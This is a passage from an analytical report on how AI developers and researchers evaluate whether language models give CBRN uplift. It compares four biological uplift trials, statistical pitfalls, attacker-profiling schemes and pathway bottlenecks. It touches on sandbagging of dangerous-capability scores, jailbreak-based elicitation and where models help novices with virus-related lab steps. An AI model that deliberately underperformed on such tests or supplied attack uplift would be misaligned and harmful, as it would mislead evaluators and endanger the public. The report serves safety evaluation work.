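Ho and Berg didn't think the evaluations were strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because the company could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

### What outsiders couldn't check

Ho and Berg had trouble interpreting many of the other tests because developers left out scoring rubrics, elicitation methods or the qualifications of red-teamers. For example, they couldn't work out what the multiplier thresholds in one of Anthropic's trials meant. Developers may have withheld some details to avoid helping attackers, but that hardly explains why they didn't give the range of possible scores. Readers also rarely learned how one company's model would do on another company's private test, which made models hard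 to compare.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin had helped write. They found that none of the three included an example benchmark question or a concrete statement of what results would overturn the company's conclusions. They also showed that a test's format can hide an improvement between models. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI had them pick one correct answer to each virology question, but o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when SecureBio had them pick every correct answer.

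AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* found a similar gap between results and conclusions. Google DeepMind said Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" and gave scores on six multiple-choice tests. Readers couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than a human expert, or safe even if it was stronger. After testing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said it no longer considered its LAB-Bench test a valid rule-out. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic didn't repeat this and said only that the models were below the threshold.

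These differences become a bigger problem when governments combine evidence from several sources. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) found in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that studies disagree even on who counts as a non-expert. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, warns that findings on the same model can look inconsistent when evaluators use different methods. Two such findings may both be correct, because one concerns what the model knows and the other concerns what people can do with it.

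### The case for imperfect tests

Critics can also ask too much of a test. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about biological risk from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, evaluations that run on a computer, trials in which people do real laboratory work, and actual incidents. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. A good laboratory trial costs millions, and researchers might manage one a year, while companies release new models every few months.

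The alternative to an imperfect test is therefore often an argument from first principles, which has its own problems. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found theoretical accounts of how AI might add to biological risk uncertain, and recommended studying how AI affects every stage of developing and using a harmful biological agent. SecureBio has government contracts to build evaluations, so it isn't a neutral judge of their value. But it acknowledges that researchers poorly understand how scores relate to harm, that answers can leak into training data, and that a company could deliberately suppress a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

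SecureBio also defends rule-outs. If a model does badly despite proper elicitation and clearly lacks certain knowledge, evaluators can be more confident that it poses "no corresponding real-world risk". SecureBio adds that a mistaken rule-out could do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a good defence of testing, but it does not answer the argument about labels, because evaluators still have to identify which risk corresponds to the test. For example, failure on virology questions rules out very little nuclear risk.

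SecureBio's own proposal for improving benchmarks also relies on this kind of detail. Researchers would search the records of a laboratory trial for points where a model helped users or failed to, then check whether benchmark questions about the same steps showed the same pattern. A cheap benchmark could then stand in for an expensive trial, much as antibody levels can stand in for a vaccine's protection. The link between benchmark and trial results would be most reliable for people and tasks like those in the original trial.

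A sufficiently specific result can even feed into an estimate of risk. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers a model that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. If the model also did significantly well in a study of operational risk, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The estimate is very uncertain, but critics can dispute each step, which they can't do with a result like "The model scored 70% on CBRN tests."

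### What a broad label is still good for

Governments and companies have to set priorities before anyone has worked out detailed scenarios. For example, the European Commission's AI Office devoted one part of a tender to monitoring how AI might widen access to CBRN threats, according to SecureBio (2026), whose consortium won the contract. The Commission could use the CBRN label to decide what expertise to pay for without claiming to know how dangerous any particular model was.

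A broad label can also leave room for threats that nobody listed. A red-teamer looking for any kind of CBRN help might notice that a model gives good advice on logistics, while one testing only laboratory troubleshooting might ignore it as out of scope. But a broad label doesn't guarantee a broad search. The chemist complains that people assume work on biological evaluations covers chemistry too, and warns that chemical problems may be overlooked as a result. Evaluators who keep a label broad to catch unlisted threats should publish a list of what they haven't tested.

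Labels can also define how far a precaution extends. When Anthropic couldn't clearly rule out the danger from Claude Opus 4, it didn't need to know which attack was most likely before adding safeguards. A filter can block hazardous questions across a whole field, but it will sometimes refuse ordinary students as well as attackers, because a beginner planning an attack may ask almost the same questions as a student. If a company later wants to relax the filter on the grounds that the model is harmless, it will need to explain which attackers it has tested for and what they were trying to do.

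## One label, different findings: biological uplift studies

Between December 2025 and February 2026, four research groups published results on how much AI models help people with little or no biology training. Two reported that models raised the odds of success more than fourfold. A third found no significant difference in a laboratory, and the fourth ran a pilot too small to support a conclusion. All four results are described as measuring biological uplift, but they aren't competing answers to one question because the groups asked people to do quite different things.

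### Answering questions and writing protocols

Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio tested whether novices do better on hard biology tasks when they have AI models (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The study had two groups of participants. Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six benchmarks over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer coding task each, either with models or without. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a virology question to 13 hours for the longest task. People working without models could search the internet but had to avoid AI, including the summaries in Google's results.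 Those working with models could also use several of them, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists averaged about 22%. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as "4.16× more accurate" overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is still a large gain, but the same ten people produced the results on six of the eight benchmarks, so the evidence is narrower than the number of benchmarks suggests. Novices also got less out of the models than they could have, scoring 25% with models on a molecular biology test where a model working alone scored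 49%.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for viral recovery, the process of recreating a virus from genetic material. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI scores feasibility on a ten-point scale, where any protocol below five lacks at least one essential component, and it tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores made sense. The report's chemistry and biology section doesn't give the number of participants, the models they used, the time they had, or the share of the internet group that succeeded.

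The result is hard to interpret because the success rate is missing. If 1% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds means about 4.5% of the model group did. If 50% of the internet group did, the figure for the model group is about 82%. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described non-experts as "almost five times more likely" to succeed, which is close to correct only if success without a model was rare. The article also said that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory. A reader could easily conclude that the non-experts had done laboratory work, although the finding concerns the protocols they wrote.

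### Working in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did put novices in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked by themselves for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had an equipped laboratory, a list of goals, and an inventory that included materials they didn't need. Both groups received safety training and four hours of training on how to use AI models, but no other teaching.

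The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a benign virus and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues treated the cell, DNA and virus tasks as the core sequence, because together they resemble the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The model group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges switched off. The people judging the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

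Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was significant. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). People with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner.

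The models were much less useful for assembling DNA. They often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them made their first requests for materials earlier than the internet group did, but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The smallest of the four studies took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. They had to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin, a task that takes about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model finished, compared with one of the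 five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people with the model and two without it.

Even the gap on the first attempt is weak evidence. If the model made no difference and the same four people would have finished in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the model group about 26% of the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with uplift but that the study was too small to establish it. They also thought the task was too easy for the internet group, which left little room for a model to help.

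| Study | Actor | Step of the pathway | Outcome, with models against internet alone | Model generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 people mostly from non-science fields; 47 with science or engineering backgrounds | Answering biology questions and doing coding tasks | Accuracy just over 17% against about 5% | Early to mid-2025 |
| AISI | Non-experts, number not stated | Writing a protocol for viral recovery | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | Not named; released by October 2025 |
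| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates | Laboratory tasks that resemble making a virus | 5.2% against 6.6% completed the core sequence | Mid-2025 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 Los Alamos employees new to wet-lab work | Getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein | 3 of 5 against 2 of 5 confirmed | OpenAI's o1, from 2024 |

### "No significant effect" and "no effect"

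The Active Site trial is too imprecise to rule out that models help novices in a laboratory. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates on the core sequence runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because very few participants completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete it. Experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so a real doubling would probably also have led to a finding of "no significant difference". The chance of detecting a tripling was 73%.

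Hong and colleagues then ran an analysis they hadn't planned, which pooled the results of all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions behind the analysis are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1, meaning that models help at least a little.

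This estimate is compatible with the main result, in which the model group did slightly worse, because a person can get further on each task and still fail to finish all three of the core ones. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached each step except the last one in assembling DNA. I would give this pattern some weight, but less than a result of the same size from an analysis chosen before the data came in.

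Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that nobody should claim safety from a non-significant difference. They recommend an equivalence test, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule out effects of that size. Their example of a worrying effect is a fivefold improvement. If that is the right threshold, the Active Site trial is fairly reassuring, because both of its intervals end at 2.62. If a doubling would be dangerous, the trial settles very little. Statistics alone cannot determine the right threshold, because it depends on how many people might attempt the harm and what would happen if more of them succeeded.

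### Conflicts that disappear and conflicts that remain

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from leaving out what people were asked to do. Novices with mid-2025 models answered hard virology questions much better than novices without them, but novices with similar models were not significantly more likely to complete a sequence of laboratory tasks. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports both findings and treats the laboratory result as a sign that models still need to improve as real-world assistants. AISI's result is consistent with both findings, because someone can write a feasible protocol and then fail to carry it out.

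The Los Alamos pilot doesn't conflict with the Active Site trial either. It had five people in each group, so its results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. Its participants also had a shorter task and an expert on hand.

The headline numbers differ partly because they use different measures. The 4.16 and 4.7 are odds ratios, while the 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. For the same results, the odds ratio is always further from 1. Active Site's result for growing cells is 1.25 as a ratio of success rates and about 1.8 as an odds ratio. Converting all the numbers to the same measure would narrow the gap but not close it.

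Findings still differ on whether people who use a model more do better. AISI mentions unpublished laboratory studies in which novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this relationship in the cell task. Neither finding is strong evidence about cause and effect, because people choose how much to use a model. A motivated participant might ask more questions and also work more carefully, while a struggling one might ask more because things keep going wrong. AISI has not published enough detail to show which of its studies resemble Active Site's.

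A simple division between knowledge and manual skill also doesn't explain all the results. Experts had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, since people usually learn sterile technique by working next to someone experienced. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded, and models helped most on this task. On the DNA task, participants had much of their trouble at a computer, where they had to work with sequences and choose materials. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models scored 77.8% on a coding task involving gene fragments, against 16.7% for those without. Those participants could already program, and their task differed from Active Site's, so either difference might explain why the results diverged. It remains unclear when a model's skill with sequences on a benchmark becomes useful to a beginner who has to choose what to order.

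No one knows whether the model group's extra progress would eventually have led to more completed sequences. Eight weeks may have been too short, or models may not help with the remaining steps. The difference matters for an attacker who has a year, and a longer trial could distinguish between the two explanations.

### How small changes in a study can move its result

The four studies differ in more than their tasks. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND project whose authors include Hong, draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They described how choices about participants, comparison groups and models could change a result. These are practitioners' judgements, and RAND did not measure how much each choice changes the result, but the four biological studies provide some examples.

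Participants' experience with AI is one such choice. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A trial of newcomers could therefore underestimate what experienced users can do. Four hours of training is probably a poor substitute for six months of practice, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

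The comparison group's resources matter at least as much. Paskov and colleagues found that comparison groups ranged from people with basic internet search to people with specialised software or access to human experts. A model will look more useful when compared with weaker alternatives. In Zhang and colleagues' longest virology task, everyone received the scientific paper that described the method they needed. The internet group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, and this was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which models brought no gain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model would have helped participants find the paper, and that handing it out removed this advantage. Providing that one document may have eliminated a large uplift, but this explanation isn't certain because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and recorded some refusals by the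 models.

The choice of equipment can also matter. In early sessions at Los Alamos, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the team switched to o1, which gave written instructions. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend choosing equipment that matches what the attacker in the threat model would have. They kept their volunteers apart because they had a lone attacker in mind, and note that a study of groups would need to let people work together.

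Models can also change during a study. One of RAND's interviewees, who was designing a cyber study, noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Active Site's participants received GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Everyone in the model group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group was still fair. But the result reflects access to a changing set of models and can't be attributed to any one of them.

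Finally, the studies differ in how much of the pathway they cover. Researchers have to narrow the possible routes to make a trial manageable. The Active Site trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't require participants to combine their separate results into a finished project. A model's skill at planning or purchasing would therefore not have improved its results in this trial.

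### No laboratory results for 2026 models

As of early October 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with a model released in 2026. The largest trial used models from the summer of 2025, and the Los Alamos pilot used an older one. These results are a poor guide to what a novice could do with current models. They also can't show that newer models help more, because better benchmark scores have already failed once to predict a trial's result.

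Anthropic has tested how well newer models help people plan experiments in writing. Hindustan Times reports that biologists with PhD-level training who used Claude Mythos worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. Every protocol still contained errors serious enough to make the experiment fail. Because the participants were experts writing plans, the finding doesn't update the laboratory result for novices.

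The Active Site trial needed the full attention of four people for more than a year, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. Hindustan Times reported that four new frontier models with better biological capabilities came out in the six months it took to publish the results. Active Site has scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told the newspaper that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences, which were one of the main obstacles for participants in 2025.

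## Specifying the actor

All four biological uplift studies recruited people new to biology, so their results show what beginners can do. A trial of postdoctoral researchers, or of a team of five, would have needed different tasks and might have produced different results. Evaluators therefore have to describe the attacker they worry about in enough detail to recruit comparable participants, equip them and set a time limit.

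The most detailed scheme for specifying the actor is in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 master's thesis at Tsinghua University by James Zhang (not the Zhang who led Scale AI's study of novices). It describes attackers by six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers, taken mostly from research on terrorism, biological weapons and cybersecurity. Zhang hasn't built a test with these tiers, so his advice on how each attribute should shape a test is still a proposal.

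### Six attributes and the settings they fix

The actor's domain knowledge determines whom testers should recruit. The tiers run from people who know nothing relevant to authorities who innovate in their field. Somewhere in the middle are people whom research on weapons programmes calls sub-experts, who have advanced theory and a specialism but no practical experience with weapons. The actor's knowledge also determines which hints to give. If the real attacker could complete the first two steps of a five-step task unaided, testers can give participants the results of those steps. Otherwise a participant might fail at step one, and the test would not show whether AI helps with step four.

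An actor's technical sophistication is their skill with AI systems, and it determines how much elicitation testers should do. An actor at the bottom tier types prompts into an existing product, so testers might try only jailbreak prompts. An actor near the top can retrain the model, so testers should also retrain it and build scaffolding around it. Zhang wants evaluators to register this choice in advance.

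An actor may be as small as one to four people who share all the work or as large as an institution with 100 or more members. The actor's organisation determines whether test participants work alone or divide the work, and whether they return for further sessions. Testing one person in one session is a poor way to represent a group that can assign planning to one member and laboratory work to another.

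Infrastructure is what the actor already has, and money determines what else they could buy. The actor's infrastructure determines which equipment and software test participants get, and Zhang asks evaluators to explain which tier their laboratory or computer setup represents. The actor's money determines the test's budget, including for computing. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers paid for more computation, so a test with a small budget can understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve.

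His money tiers, which he based on the costs of past attacks, range from below $1,000 to above $10 million. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, while the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme about $69 million. The cheap plots are a weak guide to the cost of a biological attack, because bombs and knives don't require a laboratory.

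The actor's money and time determine how many attempts should count. AI evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, pass@5 is about 10% and pass@100 is about 87%. An actor who can check each answer on a computer for a few cents could easily make 100 attempts. If each answer has to be checked in a laboratory, which costs $200 and takes a week, an actor with $1,000 can make only five.

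Time horizon includes preparation as well as the attack, and it sets the length of the trial. Zhang draws on 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. About 5% took less than a day to plan, half took up to roughly three months, and a quarter took more than nine months. Participants may also spend the first session learning their way around an unfamiliar program or laboratory, and in a short trial that time would count against the model.

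A full profile picks a tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute. The scheme allows 12,500 combinations, far more than anyone could test, so developers still have to choose the few that worry them most. Zhang works through two examples that need different tests, even though a policy could call both actors "moderately capable". The first is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone for several months with less than $1,000 and a shared university laboratory. This person already knows the science, so evaluators should recruit people with doctorates or similar training and test whether the model helps them plan. The second is a criminal group of five with at least $50,000 and no more than a week, who know little about their target. For them, evaluators should test whether the model speeds up research on targets.

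Zhang also assigns two of the example actors to tiers that don't fit their descriptions. The researcher has little experience with AI beyond consumer products, but Zhang assigns the tier for people who run models on their own machines. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but he defines their tier by ownership. The first mistake would change the test, since people who run a downloaded model don't face the filters that a company puts around its own service. Before anyone relies on the tiers, two evaluators should probably assign them separately and compare results.

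Zhang restricted the scheme to an attacker's capacities, so it omits motivation, which still affects results. A participant paid by the hour may give up after a setback that a committed attacker would work through, and a bonus for finishing only partly makes up for this.

### How developers describe attackers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers that have published policies on severe risks. Zhang went through the twelve policies as they stood in April 2026 and copied out every description of a CBRN or cyber attacker.

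Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, gave one of the most detailed descriptions in 2024. Its policy describes a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, who has three months and $1 million for computing, and "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could recruit people at this skill level and give them the same deadline and budget. The policy doesn't specify whether the actor works alone or how large a chance counts as substantial.

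Most of the other descriptions give an evaluator much less detail. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" and "well-resourced state actors". Meta mentions both "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" and "a group with extensive resources" without making the boundary between them clear. Microsoft defines a biological or chemical expert as someone with PhD-level education in a related field, but its cyber section relies on labels such as "low-skilled". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either area.

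A company whose public policy is vague may have a precise profile in its internal files, but outsiders can't check a test against a profile they haven't seen. Several companies also promise in these policies that their tests will resemble real misuse. OpenAI wants to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", and Microsoft wants elicitation to reflect the resources that actors have.

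Zhang argues that nobody can check such promises unless the company names an actor, because a test can be realistic only relative to a particular attacker. Testers who spend two days on jailbreak prompts and never retrain the model imitate a lone amateur fairly well but a funded team badly. If the policy says only "malicious actors", neither a critic nor the company can show whether the test was strong enough. This seems right about the test's design, but an actor profile can't establish whether a paid volunteer will behave like the attacker.

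Comparisons between companies also suffer. Zhang points to agencies that rate firms' environmental and social records. Ratings from six of them correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, partly because the agencies had chosen different attributes to rate. He asks each AI developer to fill in the same six fields before testing, though developers need not agree on one attacker. He also suggests that an independent body audit the profiles and keep them in a public register, so that readers could see when two companies had tested for different attackers.

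His survey also found that developers of open-weight models had published little about the attackers they had in mind. DeepSeek and MiniMax, for example, had published almost nothing. Open-weight developers arguably need an attacker profile most, because anyone can download their models' weights, and they can't recall those weights if they discover they tested for the wrong kind of attacker.

### RAND's five levels

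An older scale already attaches numbers to attackers. RAND published it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to help companies protect their models from theft. It sorts operations into five levels of operational capacity (OC), each including the capabilities of the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reuses these levels for the theft of research techniques.

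| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
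| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades |

Each level also has a title, such as "amateur attempts", but RAND tells readers to go by the definition when the two conflict. That rule avoids much of the ambiguity of labels like "well-resourced". Google DeepMind's policy uses the scale, which readers can look up, to say that the actors most likely to gain CBRN help from a model are probably less able to steal one than an OC3 group.

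To turn the levels into requirements, experts rated how feasible each method of attack was at each level, on a scale from 1 to 5. If a method scored above 1 for OC3 but not for OC2, the defence against it generally belongs in the third security level. A developer could connect actors to capability tests in the same way, by identifying which tasks each actor can already do and testing whether a model helps with tasks just beyond those.

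The ratings apply to a single operation, and RAND notes that many attempts raise the overall chance of success. Leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If each operation had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. An estimate of risk therefore needs the number of attackers and attempts as well as an attacker profile.

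The attacker's level makes little difference for some attacks. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these attacks depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

A single scale works badly for actors who are strong in one respect and weak in another. Magic's undergraduate has the time and money of an OC3 group but the headcount and perhaps the skill of OC2. The radicalised microbiologist has an OC1 budget, several months and a university laboratory, and her expertise is in a field the scale wasn't designed for. OC3 itself covers both ten professional hackers and a disgruntled employee. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues defend this grouping on the grounds that protecting against either takes a similar investment. An evaluator can't use that defence, because trials with hackers and with insiders would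 need different participants and tasks. RAND's levels are useful shorthand for cyber attackers whose resources rise together, but biological evaluations need something closer to Zhang's six fields.

### Beginners, or people with one gap

A precise profile can still describe the wrong person. Critics of novice trials, such as those run by Romero-Severson and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, think the attacker is more likely to be someone with some training who lacks one skill, such as a competent laboratory worker who has never planned a whole project. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior government biodefence researcher. Anthropic's 2026 policy names expert-backed teams as well as people with basic technical backgrounds.

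A trial of novices can easily miss help that would matter to a partly trained person. For example, a project might have five steps, the last of which is especially hard, and a model might raise anyone's chance of completing that last step from 10% to 90%. If a novice has a 50% chance at each of the other four steps, the model raises their chance of finishing the project from about 0.6% to 5.6%. If a partly trained person has a 95% chance at each of those steps, the model raises theirs from about 8% to 73%. The model gives both the same help on the last step, but in a trial with 77 novices in each group, the organisers would expect about four people to finish with the model and one or none without it, so they could easily report no significant difference.

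The critics also argue that people who know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer will probably benefit from a better model before novices do, so if a company waits for a novice to succeed, experts may have had dangerous help for years. This is a good reason to study experts early, but it doesn't make expert uplift a good threshold by itself. Developers want their models to help scientists, and a rule that restricted any model that made biologists faster would restrict nearly every model useful for biology. A threshold based on experts would have to specify a gap that separates the attacker from ordinary researchers.

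Measuring expert uplift is also harder. Novices start with roughly the same skill, so random assignment easily produces similar groups. A postdoctoral researcher with three years of cell culture and a professor with 20 years of virology are both experts, but the difference between them may be far larger than the effect of using a model. Random assignment would still work with enough participants, but experts are scarce and expensive. Many would also succeed without help, so researchers would have to measure speed or quality rather than success.

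A crossover trial avoids part of the problem by comparing each expert with themselves. Everyone does one task with the internet alone and a similar task with the internet and a model, and half of them do the task with the model first. Suppose one expert's time falls from ten hours to eight and another's from 40 to 32. The 20% saving is obvious within each person but would be hard to see in a comparison of two small groups. But the two tasks have to be equally difficult, and an expert who learns a technique from the model in the first task may use it in the second.

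There is little evidence so far on how uplift varies with the actor's expertise. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks about biological threats. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between the groups may be due to chance. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured uplift among experts or partly trained people.

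Defenders of novice trials reply that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt a biological attack, in a country where 300 million people have no biology training, 3 million have some and 200,000 have doctorates. On average, there would be 300 attackers with no training, three with some and 0.2 with doctorates. An attacker with a doctorate would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to produce equal numbers of successful attacks.

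This reply assumes that dangerous intentions are equally common at every level of training, and that novices stay novices. Neither is certain. A group can recruit a biologist, and someone with two years to spare can take courses. A trained attacker might also do more damage per attack. But the number of people at each level still matters. In the five-step example, the model would add about 15 successes among the 300 novices and only two among the three partly trained attackers.

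The result reverses if the project has ten steps, the same hard step and nine ordinary ones. The model then adds about 0.5 successes among the novices and 1.5 among the partly trained, because most novices fail at a step the model didn't help with. These figures are invented, and real attempts are much rarer, but they suggest that the two sides would need to find out how many steps a beginner would struggle with. Trials of novices make more sense if there are only a few, but if there are many, evaluators should recruit people who can already do most of them.

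## Specifying the pathway and its bottlenecks

An analyst can divide a pathway into steps, each ending in a checkable result, before choosing an actor. The bottlenecks depend on the actor, so evaluators need to know which steps would stop beginners and which would stop partly trained people before deciding which group a trial should recruit.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) gives an example from Pattern Labs, a company that builds cyber evaluations. A decision maker worries that an AI system could help software developers attack the critical infrastructure sites where they work. These insiders can already program and know the site, so help with programming or researching the site wouldn't make much difference. They probably don't know how to move between computers on the network without setting off alarms, so Gekker and colleagues would test the AI on that.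 For an outsider, researching the site might be a bottleneck too.

The bottleneck that evaluators name determines most of the task's design. Participants start with whatever the earlier steps would have produced, and they pass if they produce what the next step needs. In the insider example, the AI system's code runs from inside the network because an insider has access. Gekker and colleagues suggest a threshold at which the code spreads to other computers and does damage 10% of the time, and they would test the code against security products that the sites use.

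### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a school club wants to send a camera to the edge of space on a weather balloon and get it back. The members are practical, but few of them can program. They have a 90% chance of settling on a workable design, an 80% chance of getting the parts, a 10% chance of writing the tracking software, a 70% chance of a good launch and a 50% chance of finding the camera after it lands. If the steps are independent, the club's chance of completing all five is

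0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0252, or about 2.5%.

An AI model that raised the chance of writing the software to 40% would raise the club's overall chance to about 10%, four times as high. A model that made a workable design certain would raise it only to 2.8%, an improvement of 11%. The most that perfect help with a step can do is divide the overall chance by that step's own probability:

| Step | Chance without a model | Overall chance if the step were certain | Improvement |
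|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 90% | 2.8% | 1.1 times |
| Parts | 80% | 3.2% | 1.25 times |
| Software | 10% | 25.2% | 10 times |
| Launch | 70% | 3.6% | 1.4 times |
| Finding the camera | 50% | 5.0% | 2 times |

A club of programmers might have a 95% chance of writing the software. Perfect help with the software would then improve their overall chance of success by only about 5%, and their weakest step would be finding the camera.

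The estimates so far assume one try at each step, but rewriting software costs almost nothing. With five independent tries, the club's chance of getting the software right is 41% without the model, about the same as one try with it, and 92% with the model. The model then multiplies the club's overall chance by about 2.3 instead of four, and finding the camera becomes the weakest step. In practice, someone who can't program may make the same mistake five times, so 41% is probably too high. Each launch uses up a balloon and a tank of gas, so the club may get only one launch. Evaluators therefore have to set the number of tries separately for each step.

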